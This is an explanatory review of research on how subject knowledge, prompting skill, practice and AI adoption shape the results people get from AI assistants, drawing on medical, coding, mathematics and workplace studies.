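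To measure conversational skill, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate each participant's prompts from 0 to 5. Prompts scored higher if the user filled a gap in the model's information, explained how much they already knew, asked the model to check something, or was polite. Prompts scored lower if the user wrote "answer this question" without including the question, or typed keywords as if into a search engine.

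Users with higher scores did better with AI, and the scores were more closely related to performance with AI than to performance without it. The estimated difference was 0.65 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 1.26, but under some other reasonable statistical assumptions the interval included zero. A narrower rating that left out things like politeness gave a larger estimate of 1.53, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.57.

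Even if the relationship between theory of mind and collaborative ability is real, it explains little of the variation between people. The correlation between theory of mind and the part of collaborative ability unrelated to solo ability was 0.22, which corresponds to roughly 5% of the variance.

The AI's response also tended to be better when a user's prompt showed more theory of mind than that user's other prompts. Because this compares each user with themselves, a stable characteristic such as education or experience with AI cannot explain it. The relationship also held after Riedl and Weidmann controlled for prompt length, spelling mistakes, the number of turns and how closely the prompt followed the original question.

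These results do not show that thinking about the model's knowledge causes better responses, mainly because the ratings come from the prompts themselves. A prompt that supplies a missing fact gets a higher rating for theory of mind, and it also gets a better response because it contains the fact, even if the user copied the prompt from someone else. Comparing users with themselves does not solve this, because a person may write a better prompt for a question they find more interesting. Riedl and Weidmann partly address the problem by rating each user on their prompts for other questions, but a habit of writing complete prompts could still raise both a user's rating and the quality of the responses they get.

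The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot establish cause. An experiment could do so by randomly choosing some people to be taught to consider what the model lacks before they write, and comparing them with people who practised for the same time without that advice.

A measure that does not depend on prompts would also help. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small pilot study that used a questionnaire to measure perspective-taking, a closely related capacity. Participants predicted real events, such as economic and political outcomes, some with AI and some without. Among those with AI, participants who scored higher on perspective-taking tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), while reasoning ability made almost no difference.

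That seems to support the theory-of-mind explanation, but perspective-taking was at least as strongly related to accuracy among people without AI, with a correlation of about −0.45. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, by contrast, the advantage appeared only with AI. Ming's participants also worked in teams of three, so being good at perspective-taking may have helped them work with their teammates. Theory of mind is a plausible description of what good collaborators do, but the evidence that it causes their success is still weak.

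### Why one study finds a loss and the other a gain

In the medical experiment, people using the model did much worse than the model alone. Riedl and Weidmann report the opposite for GPT-4o, with people using it doing better than it did alone. Much of this disagreement comes from how each study measured the model's performance alone.

Their figures for the models, 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama-3.1-8B, match a test in which the model had to reply with a single letter. That left it no room to work through the problem. Chang and colleagues also tested the models without this restriction, as people would normally use them. Averaging their results over all 396 questions gives a different picture:

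| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, replying with one letter | 71% | 39% |
| Model alone, replying freely | 87% | 64% |
| Person who went straight to the AI | 78% | 69% |

People using GPT-4o were 7 points more accurate than the model alone when it had to answer with one letter, but 9 points less accurate than the model alone when it could reply freely. The second comparison is fairer because the participants' chatbot could also reply freely. So both studies found that people got less out of GPT-4o than it could do alone.

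People using Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than the model alone, but nearly all of the gain came from moral reasoning. Llama alone got 49% of those questions right, people with Llama got 72%, and people alone got 79%. People improved on the model's score mostly because they were better at these questions than it was, and they would have done at least as well without it. In mathematics and physics, people with Llama did about as well (69%) as Llama alone (68%).

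The one-letter test also weakens one of Riedl and Weidmann's arguments that people do more than adopt the AI's answers. They found that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve, but they used the one-letter test to identify those questions. GPT-4o could probably solve many of them when it was allowed to write out its reasoning.

Another of their analyses avoids this problem by using the free replies. On questions that both the person and the model would probably get wrong alone, people with AI were 4.6 points more accurate than if they had always relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1). So working together does seem to help, but the benefit is much smaller than the gains of 16 and 24 points.

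Those larger gains are also relative to people with no help, because Chang and colleagues told participants not to use outside tools. The control group in the medical experiment could search the internet. If the people answering physics questions had been able to do that too, AI might have given them a smaller advantage.

The loss is still much larger on naming medical conditions (about 60 points) than on exam questions with GPT-4o (9 points). One likely reason is that the medical participants had to pick the important symptoms out of a longer description, without knowing which ones a doctor would care about. An exam question is short and almost everything in it matters, so the user can do well by typing it out.

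Another reason is the format of the answer. With four options, a user can tell something is wrong when the model's answer is not among them, and can easily match a correct answer to its letter. The medical participants had to choose from whatever conditions the model mentioned. The conversations reflect this difference. When exam participants gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o could always solve alone, it had told them the right answer only 36% of the time, so most of these failures did not come from users ignoring a correct answer. In the medical experiment, by contrast, ignored suggestions accounted for more than half the loss.

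The medical experiment's multiple-choice question supports the same conclusion. When choosing a healthcare service, people scored only about 12 points below the models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models were right only 56.3% of the time, which left less room for a gap. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that test format also affects how badly health chatbots themselves appear to judge urgency.

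The kind of task also matters. Many people can check a step in an elementary mathematics problem, and most have their own views on moral questions, but few can judge whether a headache suggests a migraine or a bleed around the brain.

Daniel's question about his café is more like the medical task than the exam, because he has to decide which records are relevant and work out an explanation without four options to choose from. The loss for questions like his is therefore probably closer to the medical result. It should be smaller when the user can test the answer directly, for example by running a piece of code.

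## Subject knowledge, practice and use of a model's full effort

In short experiments like these, researchers choose the tasks and most participants have no special knowledge of them. Such experiments can't show whether people get better at using AI over months, or how much it helps to know the subject well. Records of real use can help answer both questions, but users aren't randomly assigned experience or subject knowledge, so it is harder to tell what causes the differences between them.

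### What six months of practice adds

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) studied a sample of one million Claude conversations from one week in February 2026. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude judged from the transcript whether each conversation had succeeded.

| Comparison | Lead of longer-term users | Explanation the comparison removes |
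|---|---|---|
| All conversations | about 5 points | none |
| Same task | about 3 points | They bring tasks that tend to go well |
| Same task, model, type of use and country | about 4 points | They also choose better models, or differ in where they live or what they use Claude for |

For the second row, Anthropic sorted conversations into narrow groups, such as financial analysis of specific companies, and compared longer-term and newer users only within each group. The lead shrank by about two points, so some of it came from the tasks people brought. Adding the controls in the third row raised the lead slightly.

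One of those controls removes the effect of choosing a suitable model, which is part of prompting skill, so a user who succeeds by switching to a stronger model gets no credit for it in the third row. Improvement in models over time can't explain the lead, however, because all the conversations took place in the same week.

None of these comparisons follows a person over time. People who signed up early may have been more technical from the start. Matching on task and country doesn't remove that difference, because an accountant and a non-accountant in the same country can ask for the same financial analysis.

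Survivorship is another problem, because people who get poor results are more likely to stop using Claude. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half succeed in 70% of their conversations and half in 50%, and nobody ever improves. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the average is 60%. Six months later, 40 of the more successful half are still using Claude, but only 20 of the others. The average among those who remain is (40 × 70% + 20 × 50%) / 60, or 63.3%. Dropout alone has put them 3.3 points ahead of a similar group of new users.

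Anthropic found a lead of about that size. It acknowledges both problems and expects to separate their effects from learning as it gathers more data. It would be most useful to compare each person's later conversations with their own early ones, on the same model and similar tasks.

Other differences between the groups suggest that they were not alike to begin with. For every additional year since sign-up, the schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rose by almost a year. Using a chatbot probably doesn't educate people that fast, though they may learn to give it harder work. Longer-term users were also 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work, and they more often refined a result over several turns instead of handing over the whole task.

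The data could also understate the benefit of practice. The age of an account is a poor measure of experience, since a new Claude user may have used ChatGPT for years, and someone with an old account may have hardly used it. Claude's judgement of success can also miss failures that leave no trace in the conversation. Daniel's chat about his café could easily pass for a success, because he left without complaining. By contrast, a user who notices mistakes and objects to them leaves a record of those mistakes.

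So experience may well improve people's results, but these data don't establish that it does. Even if practice accounted for the whole four-point lead, the effect would be fairly modest.

### Knowing the subject

The difference associated with subject knowledge is larger. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code is a coding agent that reads files, writes code and runs commands on its own between the user's instructions. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

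A Claude model read each transcript and graded how well the user seemed to know the subject of the task, on a five-level scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The grade applies to the task, not the user's job. An accountant who has never programmed in Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and notice when it gets a case wrong.

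The strictest measure of a good outcome was "verified success". The model had to judge that the user had achieved their goal, and the transcript had to contain firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, a saved change to the project's code that matched the work, or explicit confirmation from the user.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
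| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, and account for whether the user worked in software. Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working grasp of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit.

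"Trouble" here means clear signs of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Novices gave up about three times as often as others, which fits the idea that knowledge helps people see what went wrong and what to try next. But experts' troubled sessions involved work worth about twice as much, which suggests that they got stuck on harder problems. That would make recovery harder for experts, so the table could understate how much their knowledge helps. Alternatively, when a novice gets stuck on a routine problem, the session may be unusually hard to rescue, in which case the table could overstate it.

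More knowledgeable users also got more work out of each instruction. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. Much of this gap reflects differences in the kind of work. With controls for those and several other differences, including the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over four steps, that compounds to about 41% more actions (1.09⁴) and 63% more output (1.13⁴), far less than the gap without controls.

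Training in software made surprisingly little difference to success. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The success rate for each of the ten largest occupations was within seven percentage points of the rate for software engineers, and managers did slightly better than the engineers. A lawyer who knows which clauses a contract needs can apparently direct an agent to write a script that looks for them.

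Still, lawyers who use a coding agent are probably not typical lawyers, and their scripts may be simpler than a software engineer's work. The result shows that people without a coding background can do well with a coding agent, but not that a randomly chosen lawyer would.

### Two ratings from one transcript

The coding study's main weakness is that a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user's directions are likely to seem clear in hindsight if the session goes well, while similar directions may seem vague if Claude misunderstands and the user flounders. The outcome could then affect the expertise rating, rather than expertise affecting the outcome.

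The two ratings also rely on some of the same evidence. A user who asks Claude to run the tests may get a higher expertise rating for knowing what to check, and if the tests pass, they also provide the evidence needed for verified success. Someone who had learned only this habit could therefore score well on both without knowing much about the subject.

Some of the overlap is legitimate. Users who correct Claude get a higher expertise rating, and their corrections probably do improve the result. This is one way knowledge should help, as it did when Ruth caught the mistake about her manager's salary.

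Novices trail experts by 14 to 15 points on at least partial success, which doesn't require passing tests or saved changes. The gap on verified success is about the same, so it doesn't seem to come from experts leaving more evidence, although the looser measure still depends on a model's reading of the same text. Among occupations, the five-point gap in verified success between software workers and others shrinks to one point on the looser measure (89% against 88%). Software workers may therefore succeed about as often as others but leave clearer proof.

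Anthropic checked some of its ratings against automatically recorded data. When the model classified a session as creating or changing code, the records showed code changes more than 90% of the time. This supports the classification of the work but is little evidence about expertise. The ratings also agreed with those of a stronger model in most sessions, but two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic thinks the sessions may be too long and complex for human ratings to be a reliable standard.

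Rating expertise only from the user's opening request would reduce the circularity, because the session's outcome could not influence the rating. Expertise could also be rated from the same person's other sessions, much as Riedl and Weidmann rated people on their prompts for other questions. Without such a check, the twofold difference in verified success probably overstates the effect of knowledge. The effect is still unlikely to be zero, because knowing what a correct result looks like should help people ask for it and recognise it.

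### Medical students with a ready-made prompt

A randomised trial with independent grading avoids that circularity. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), 68 medical students in Germany diagnosed three written cases. All of them could use Google and medical websites, and half could also use GPT-4o. Two rheumatologists graded the diagnoses without knowing which group each came from.

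Students with GPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students who used search. By contrast, members of the public in Bean and colleagues' experiment did worse with AI models, including GPT-4o, than with their usual resources.

Medical knowledge is an obvious explanation for the contrast, but everyone in the trial had some, so the trial can't confirm it. Unlike the public, the students also received a standard first prompt and instructions to enter the complete case, and they had to try again if they left anything out. This largely prevented the loss that missing facts caused in the experiment with the public. Nobody recorded how often students had to try again, so it isn't clear how they would have done unaided.

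The students with GPT-4o also had a second chance at each case, since they first diagnosed it without the model. They spent 505 seconds on average, compared with 287 in the other group. They also seem to have started out ahead, because their odds of a correct diagnosis with the model were seven times those of the other group but only about four times their own odds before they consulted it.

Students with GPT-4o scored 77.5%, compared with 71.6% for the model alone. Based on the reported percentages, the difference was six diagnoses out of 102.

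| Correct first diagnoses | Rheumatoid arthritis case | Other two cases combined |
|---|---|---|
| Students without GPT-4o | 19 of 34 | 14 of 68 |
| GPT-4o alone | 6 of 34 | 67 of 68 |
| Students with GPT-4o | 18 of 34 | 61 of 68 |

In two cases GPT-4o was almost always right, and students were right slightly less often because they didn't always follow it. Their entire advantage over the model came from the third case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. GPT-4o usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins before the age of 16.

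Before consulting GPT-4o, 25 of the 34 students had diagnosed this case correctly, but only 18 did afterwards. Their knowledge protected many of them from the model's mistake, but as a group they would have done better to ignore the model. Two students asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their correct diagnosis. They drew on domain expertise to do this, since a person has to know or suspect that there is an age limit before asking about it.

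Students who used GPT-4o were also worse at telling when they were right. In the group without it, more confident students were more often correct, but among those who used it, confidence had no clear relationship to accuracy.

Roemer and colleagues tested only three cases at one university, and recruited partly through seminars on digital medicine. Some students may have discussed the cases with others who took part later. Researchers could measure how much medical knowledge contributes by giving students and members of the public the same prompt and the same complete cases. If the public did nearly as well as the students, most of the difference from Bean and colleagues' experiment would come from the prompt and the complete information.

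### Reasoning tokens and stronger models

Users can also get more from a model by having it put more work into an answer, which OpenAI measures in reasoning tokens. The sevenfold difference it reported between heavy and typical users was among people on the same ChatGPT Plus plan, so a more expensive plan can't explain it.

Part of the difference is that heavy users use ChatGPT more, but they also use almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message as the typical user. If that figure and the sevenfold figure describe the same people, heavy users send somewhat more than twice as many messages. OpenAI's employees use 15 times as many tokens as the typical Plus user, and more than five times as many per message.

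These figures measure use, not benefit. Daniel could ask the same question about his café on the slowest setting. The model might then reason at length but, without details about the business, give him much the same generic list, and he would still look more like a power user in OpenAI's data. Heavy users may also have harder problems, which lead the model to reason for longer.

In an OpenAI survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose jobs suit AI would probably both use more features and save more time, even if the features themselves made little difference.

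Some users seem unaware of the features they have, or uninterested in them. Among active users of ChatGPT's plan for large companies, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. According to heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, the 19% may have jobs with no data to analyse. That explanation is less convincing for reasoning and search, which are useful in most office jobs.

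heise online points out that OpenAI has a commercial interest in presenting low use as a problem, and that its report also promotes its programmes for governments. It adds that the figures don't establish a causal link to productivity, and that OpenAI can't see what people do with other companies' models. A person who looks like a light user of ChatGPT may be doing their difficult work in Claude. These criticisms don't make the token counts wrong, and OpenAI itself calls them an imperfect proxy. Anthropic also has an interest in finding that people who stay with its product do better.

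Data on which model people choose have similar limits. Claude's paying users can pick Opus, a stronger model that uses up their allowance faster, instead of the default, Sonnet. In Anthropic's February sample, they used Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. On Claude's website, the share of conversations using Opus was 1.5 percentage points higher for each additional $10 in a task's hourly wage. A task that pays $70 an hour would therefore have an Opus share only 6 points higher than one that pays $30. For developers who connect to Claude through their own software, the difference would be about 11 points.

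If wages are a rough guide to a task's difficulty, people match the model to the task, but only loosely. This may be reasonable, since Sonnet may already be good enough for most tutoring, and students may be saving their usage allowance.

More reasoning improves answers to some questions, as it did for GPT-5 in Ku's law test. OpenAI's data can't show how often a typical user's ordinary requests would benefit. A company could find out by randomly giving some users more reasoning than they would normally get and checking whether those users solved their problems more often.

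### Thousands of single prompts and one guided proof

The argument that skilled users get more from a model is weakest where the model can do expert work from a single request. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems in mathematics. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro.

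According to figures in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of all the problems attempted. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs, and 14 others needed repairs. At least three of the problems were important enough that solving one could earn a mathematician a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

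Open problems in mathematics suit this approach unusually well. Mathematicians have already stated them precisely, often over decades, so a short prompt can contain everything the model needs, whereas Daniel's question left out nearly everything that mattered. Someone with no mathematical training could, in principle, paste in an open problem and get back a proof.

That person would have trouble knowing what had been proved, though. Many of the proofs are written in Lean, a language that allows a computer to check them. But the check confirms only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, and it takes some knowledge of mathematics to tell whether that statement matches the original problem. Choosing which 4,000 problems to try also takes expertise.

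It is also unclear how much expertise went into the prompts. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. A single prompt can be a bare statement of the problem or include pages of hints from a specialist. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objects that outsiders don't know what procedure OpenAI used, including whether it was iterative. The release is therefore good evidence that a long conversation with an expert is often unnecessary, but weaker evidence that a novice would have got the same results.

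One of the most important results, on the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the conjecture is that they all lie on its centre line. OpenAI's model proved that there are none to the right of 7/8 and, by symmetry, none to the left of 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip. Leech and colleagues infer from OpenAI's remark about the procedure that the proof took far more than three hours of computing.

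On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean long. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked all 175,187 files and found no errors. A second, independently written checker also accepted the proof.

This was a long collaboration rather than a single request. Alpöge had been preparing to work on the hypothesis since student days. By Alpöge's account, the work started from a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas worked well together. Alpöge looked for a comparable setting in the real problem and guided Claude towards it. Alpöge also recognised that an argument OpenAI had published was a weaker version of a method already used to solve a related problem, which helped.

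From there, Claude did much of the work in an area of mathematics that Alpöge admits to knowing only a little about, and its suggestions went well beyond Alpöge's own. The division of labour resembles the one in the coding sessions, where people mostly decided what to do and Claude mostly decided how to do it. Expertise seems to have mattered most here for choosing a direction.

One success can't show that the guidance was necessary. Claude might have found the same direction from a single prompt, given enough time. Alpöge also works for the company that makes Claude, and may have had access to models and computing that other mathematicians lack.

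Still, the two cases suggest when expert steering is likely to matter. It adds little when the problem is fully stated and a model can solve it in one attempt. It may add more when there are many possible approaches, each attempt takes a lot of computing, and a person can tell which approach is promising. The roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI reported no result would be a good place to test this. Mathematicians could work with the model on some of them, while the model worked alone on others, using the same amount of computing.

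Mathematicians can also check proofs by computer, an advantage most subjects lack. Alpöge could follow Claude's reasoning into unfamiliar areas because Lean would catch any mistake in the proof. The medical students had no such check when GPT-4o suggested a childhood disease for a 20-year-old, and Daniel has none for advice about his café.

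## Whether AI narrows or widens differences between people

Several workplace experiments have found that AI narrows the differences between people, with the weakest workers gaining most. In other settings it widened them, as one might expect if subject knowledge helps people get more out of AI. It helped people who were already doing well and did little for the rest, or even harmed them. Much of this disagreement seems to come from how much judgement the work left to the user.

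### Where weaker workers gained most

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who gained access to an AI assistant at different times. According to *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026), the assistant was trained on millions of earlier conversations and suggested questions to ask and ways to explain the answer. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained around 30%, and the quality of their work improved. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

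Customer support agents two months into the job did about as well with the AI assistant as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the assistant spread the best agents' practices to newer agents. That would explain why the best agents gained so little, since they already worked that way.

Workplace studies can't show much about differences in education, because people who do the same job at the same company tend to have similar schooling. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a randomised experiment outside companies, with 1,174 adults in Argentina. The less educated group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any further degree, while the more educated group had completed more than half of one.

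Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria, along with a report containing text, a chart and a table. They had to answer three questions about the cause and propose a solution, and could earn up to about $18 in gift cards. About half could use a GPT-4.1 assistant that already had the report.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
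|---|---|---|---|
| Found the root cause, without AI | 49.5% | 64.7% | 15.2 points |
| Found the root cause, with AI | 84.1% | 88.1% | 4.0 points |
| Overall score, without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Overall score, with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |

The overall scores are in standard deviations, and zero is the average for less educated people without AI. Access to AI closed about three quarters of the gap in overall score between more and less educated people. Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it.

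The exact fraction is uncertain because, by the reported standard error, the remaining gap could be anywhere from zero to about 0.31 standard deviations. The scale's upper limit may also have hidden part of the more educated group's advantage, since 21% of that group scored at least 9.75 out of 10 with AI, compared with 13% of the less educated group. A model did the grading, which seems reliable because two students who graded a sample without knowing who had used AI agreed closely with its scores.

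Riedl and Weidmann's finding that AI reduced the variance in people's ability by 59% points the same way.

### Where weaker businesses fell further behind

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a 2023 experiment in which Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave 322 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 business adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp. According to Columbia Business School, another 318 owners received training guides from the International Labour Organization instead. The researchers asked owners about revenue and profit three times before the adviser became available and four times afterwards. They combined the answers into one index and split the owners at the median of their earlier performance.

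Otis and colleagues found that the AI adviser had no statistically significant effect on average. But it made the initially weaker businesses do nearly 10% worse, while the stronger ones may have done over 15% better.

The weaker businesses' loss is better established than the stronger ones' gain. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The difference between the two groups is also fairly secure, with a corrected p-value of 0.02. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports the 15% gain without mentioning its uncertainty.

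Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, while stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One began selling cold drinks to customers waiting at a car wash, and another rented out gaming accessories at an internet café. Daniel made the same mistake as the weaker owners when he chose a price change from a list that could apply to any café.

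Past revenue and profit are only a rough measure of judgement, because they also depend on location, savings and luck. A struggling owner might cut prices because doing so costs nothing up front, rather than because they can't recognise a better idea. But the weaker owners also spent more on advertising, so a shortage of cash probably isn't the whole explanation.

### When users have to judge the advice

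Each support agent had a customer with a specific problem, and the AI assistant suggested what to say next, while the Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask the AI and then choose among suggestions of very uneven quality.

If every suggestion from an AI assistant raises profits by 5%, it doesn't matter which one a business owner picks. Suppose instead that an assistant's good suggestions raise profits by 15% and its bad ones lower them by 15%. An owner who picks a good one 70% of the time gains 6% on average, while one who does so 30% of the time loses 6%. Both received the same advice, and the average effect across the two is zero. Otis and colleagues use a similar illustration to explain their results.

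So the first assistant substitutes for skill, while the second makes skill more valuable. David Holtz, who worked on the Kenyan experiment, told Columbia Business School what he concluded from it: "You need expertise as a complement to AI access".

In the Kenyan data, the difference between the two groups' results seems better explained by skill at judging answers than by skill at asking questions, since their questions were alike. But comparing the questions' topics and words could have missed a crucial difference between them.

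The chatbot format alone doesn't make an assistant widen gaps. The Argentine participants also used a chatbot, but the boss's email specified what to find out and the assistant already had all the relevant facts, so they didn't have to do the part of the work that Daniel got wrong. Among those who used the assistant, 64% pasted its text into their answer in full, and judgement adds little when the pasted answer is usually right.

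This explanation fits some of the other studies that Cruces and colleagues review. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI raised management consultants' performance on tasks that suited it by 43% among the weaker half and 17% among the stronger half. Roldan found that AI helped the stronger participants more in a university debating competition. Judgement should matter more in debating, because debaters have to choose among possible arguments and use them effectively against an opponent.

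Studies of software developers disagree about who gains more from AI. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers in three field experiments with 4,867 people. Daniotti and colleagues, using data on more than 160,000 developers, found the gains concentrated among experienced ones. Both studied programming, so the type of work can't explain the difference by itself. The experiments assigned access to AI, whereas developers in the larger dataset chose whether to adopt it, which may explain some of the disagreement.

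### Who the less skilled users are

These studies define weaker users as people who are new to a job, have less education or run less profitable businesses, and these groups may have little in common. In the Kenyan experiment, 53% of the owners had completed college. The adviser's effect also didn't differ significantly between owners who already used ChatGPT every week and those who didn't, so familiarity with AI apparently did little to protect them from bad advice.

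If prompting skill closely followed social class, AI could add to people's existing disadvantages. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 people in the UK and US, who placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder and supplied 6,482 prompts from their past chatbot use. The researchers grouped the bottom three steps as lower class and the top three as upper class.

Upper-class participants wrote shorter prompts, averaging 18.4 words compared with 27.0 for lower-class participants. Their language was slightly more abstract, scoring 2.57 compared with 2.66 on a scale where 5 is the most concrete. Lower-class participants used more greetings and thanks, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

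Bassignana and colleagues did not measure the quality of the answers, so their findings don't show that lower-class users prompt badly. A longer, more concrete prompt may well contain more of the facts a model needs. The prompts were also hard to tell apart by class. A simple program that guessed a writer's class from the words in the prompts scored 39 out of 100, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common class. The sample came from an online platform for paid survey work, and some participants may have had a chatbot invent their prompts.

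The subjects of the prompts differed more clearly. One lower-class participant asked about the best way to reduce debt, while an upper-class participant asked how long to invest for. A bad answer may harm the first person more, even if both are equally good at prompting.

The Argentine chat logs are better evidence about skill because everyone had the same task. Both education groups sent almost three messages on average and sought help with about 61% of the task. More educated people were 6.7 percentage points more likely to open with a highly specific request and 10 points less likely to paste the assistant's text in full. These differences are modest and may partly reflect experience, since 77% of the more educated group had used AI before, compared with 68% of the less educated group.

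### Differences in adoption

Gaps in who uses AI at all look larger than these gaps in skill. In the survey by Bassignana and colleagues, upper-class participants used chatbots more often, and middle- and upper-class participants used them more for work and study.

*Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of US employees use AI at work at least weekly. The figure comes from research with the polling company Gallup on "quality jobs", which offer benefits such as fair pay, a safe workplace, chances to advance and a predictable schedule. In Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), which surveyed more than 17,000 workers, 52% of weekly AI users had a quality job, compared with 32% of people who never use AI. The study found that 41% of workers overall have quality jobs. If the same share applies to employees, about 36% of those in quality jobs use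 AI weekly, compared with about 23% of other employees.

Jones (2026) writes in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that the gains in speed and creativity that users report go disproportionately to people who already have good jobs. This doesn't show that AI improves people's jobs, since office work tends to offer both better conditions and more uses for AI. Gallup's definition of a quality job also includes having a say in how an employer introduces technology, which could make someone more likely to use AI.

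The type of job explains only part of the difference in AI adoption. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use AI, so people who do very similar work often differ in whether they use it.

Adoption could cancel out the narrowing that experiments find. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey by an advocacy group and the polling company Ipsos, reports that 80% of college graduates use AI at work at least occasionally. Among workers without a degree who earn less than $50,000, half never do. As a rough illustration, suppose that these rates applied to the Argentine task:

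| | Less educated | More educated |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from access to AI (standard deviations) | 1.242 | 0.834 |
| Share who use it | 50% | 80% |
| Average gain across the whole group | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The gap between the groups would then grow slightly, from 0.55 to 0.59, even though less educated users gain more. With these gains, AI narrows the gap only if less educated people use it at least two thirds as often as more educated people. The calculation combines an Argentine experiment with an American survey, and AI would not help much in some non-users' jobs. Still, it shows that the same tool can narrow differences among its users while widening them across society.

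Surveys of AI's benefits do not separate skill from adoption. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that the 9% of American workers who say AI saves them at least eight hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved. Reported savings rise steeply with education, income and seniority. Some of the workers who report the largest savings may be unusually skilled with AI, but others may have more work that it can do.

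Even if workers' productivity becomes more equal, incomes may not. Leigh argues that AI could narrow wage gaps while moving income from workers to the owners of companies and other capital.

### When a small gap in skill matters

A small difference in skill could grow if people who get better results use AI more and therefore learn faster. Suppose two people start with equal skill, but one improves by 1% a month and the other by 0.8%. After a year the first is about 2% ahead, and after five years about 13%.

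There is little evidence that prompting skill widens differences between people over time. People often improve quickly at first and then level off, and in Anthropic's data, longer-term users were only a few points ahead of newer ones. In customer support, AI helped newer workers catch up. Developers also keep making old prompting skills obsolete, for example by training models to reason without being asked.

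Cruces and colleagues tested a first step of the compounding argument by taking the assistant away after the main task. Participants then explained the root cause from memory and answered two multiple-choice questions. Less educated people who had used AI did 0.17 standard deviations better than those who hadn't, while more educated people showed no clear gain. If the compounding argument were right, the more educated should have gained more, but the difference between the two effects isn't statistically significant.

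Effort mattered more. Among participants who got a lot of help from the assistant, those who spent longer than average on the task scored 0.73 in the follow-up, while those who finished faster scored 0.07, even though their answers to the main task had been equally good. Someone who pastes in AI answers can therefore keep up with a colleague while learning less, and fall behind when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Participants chose how long to spend, so interest or ability may explain part of the difference. The fast, heavily assisted users were about as common in the less educated group (21%) as in the more educated group (24%), so this difference in learning might not widen the gap between those groups.

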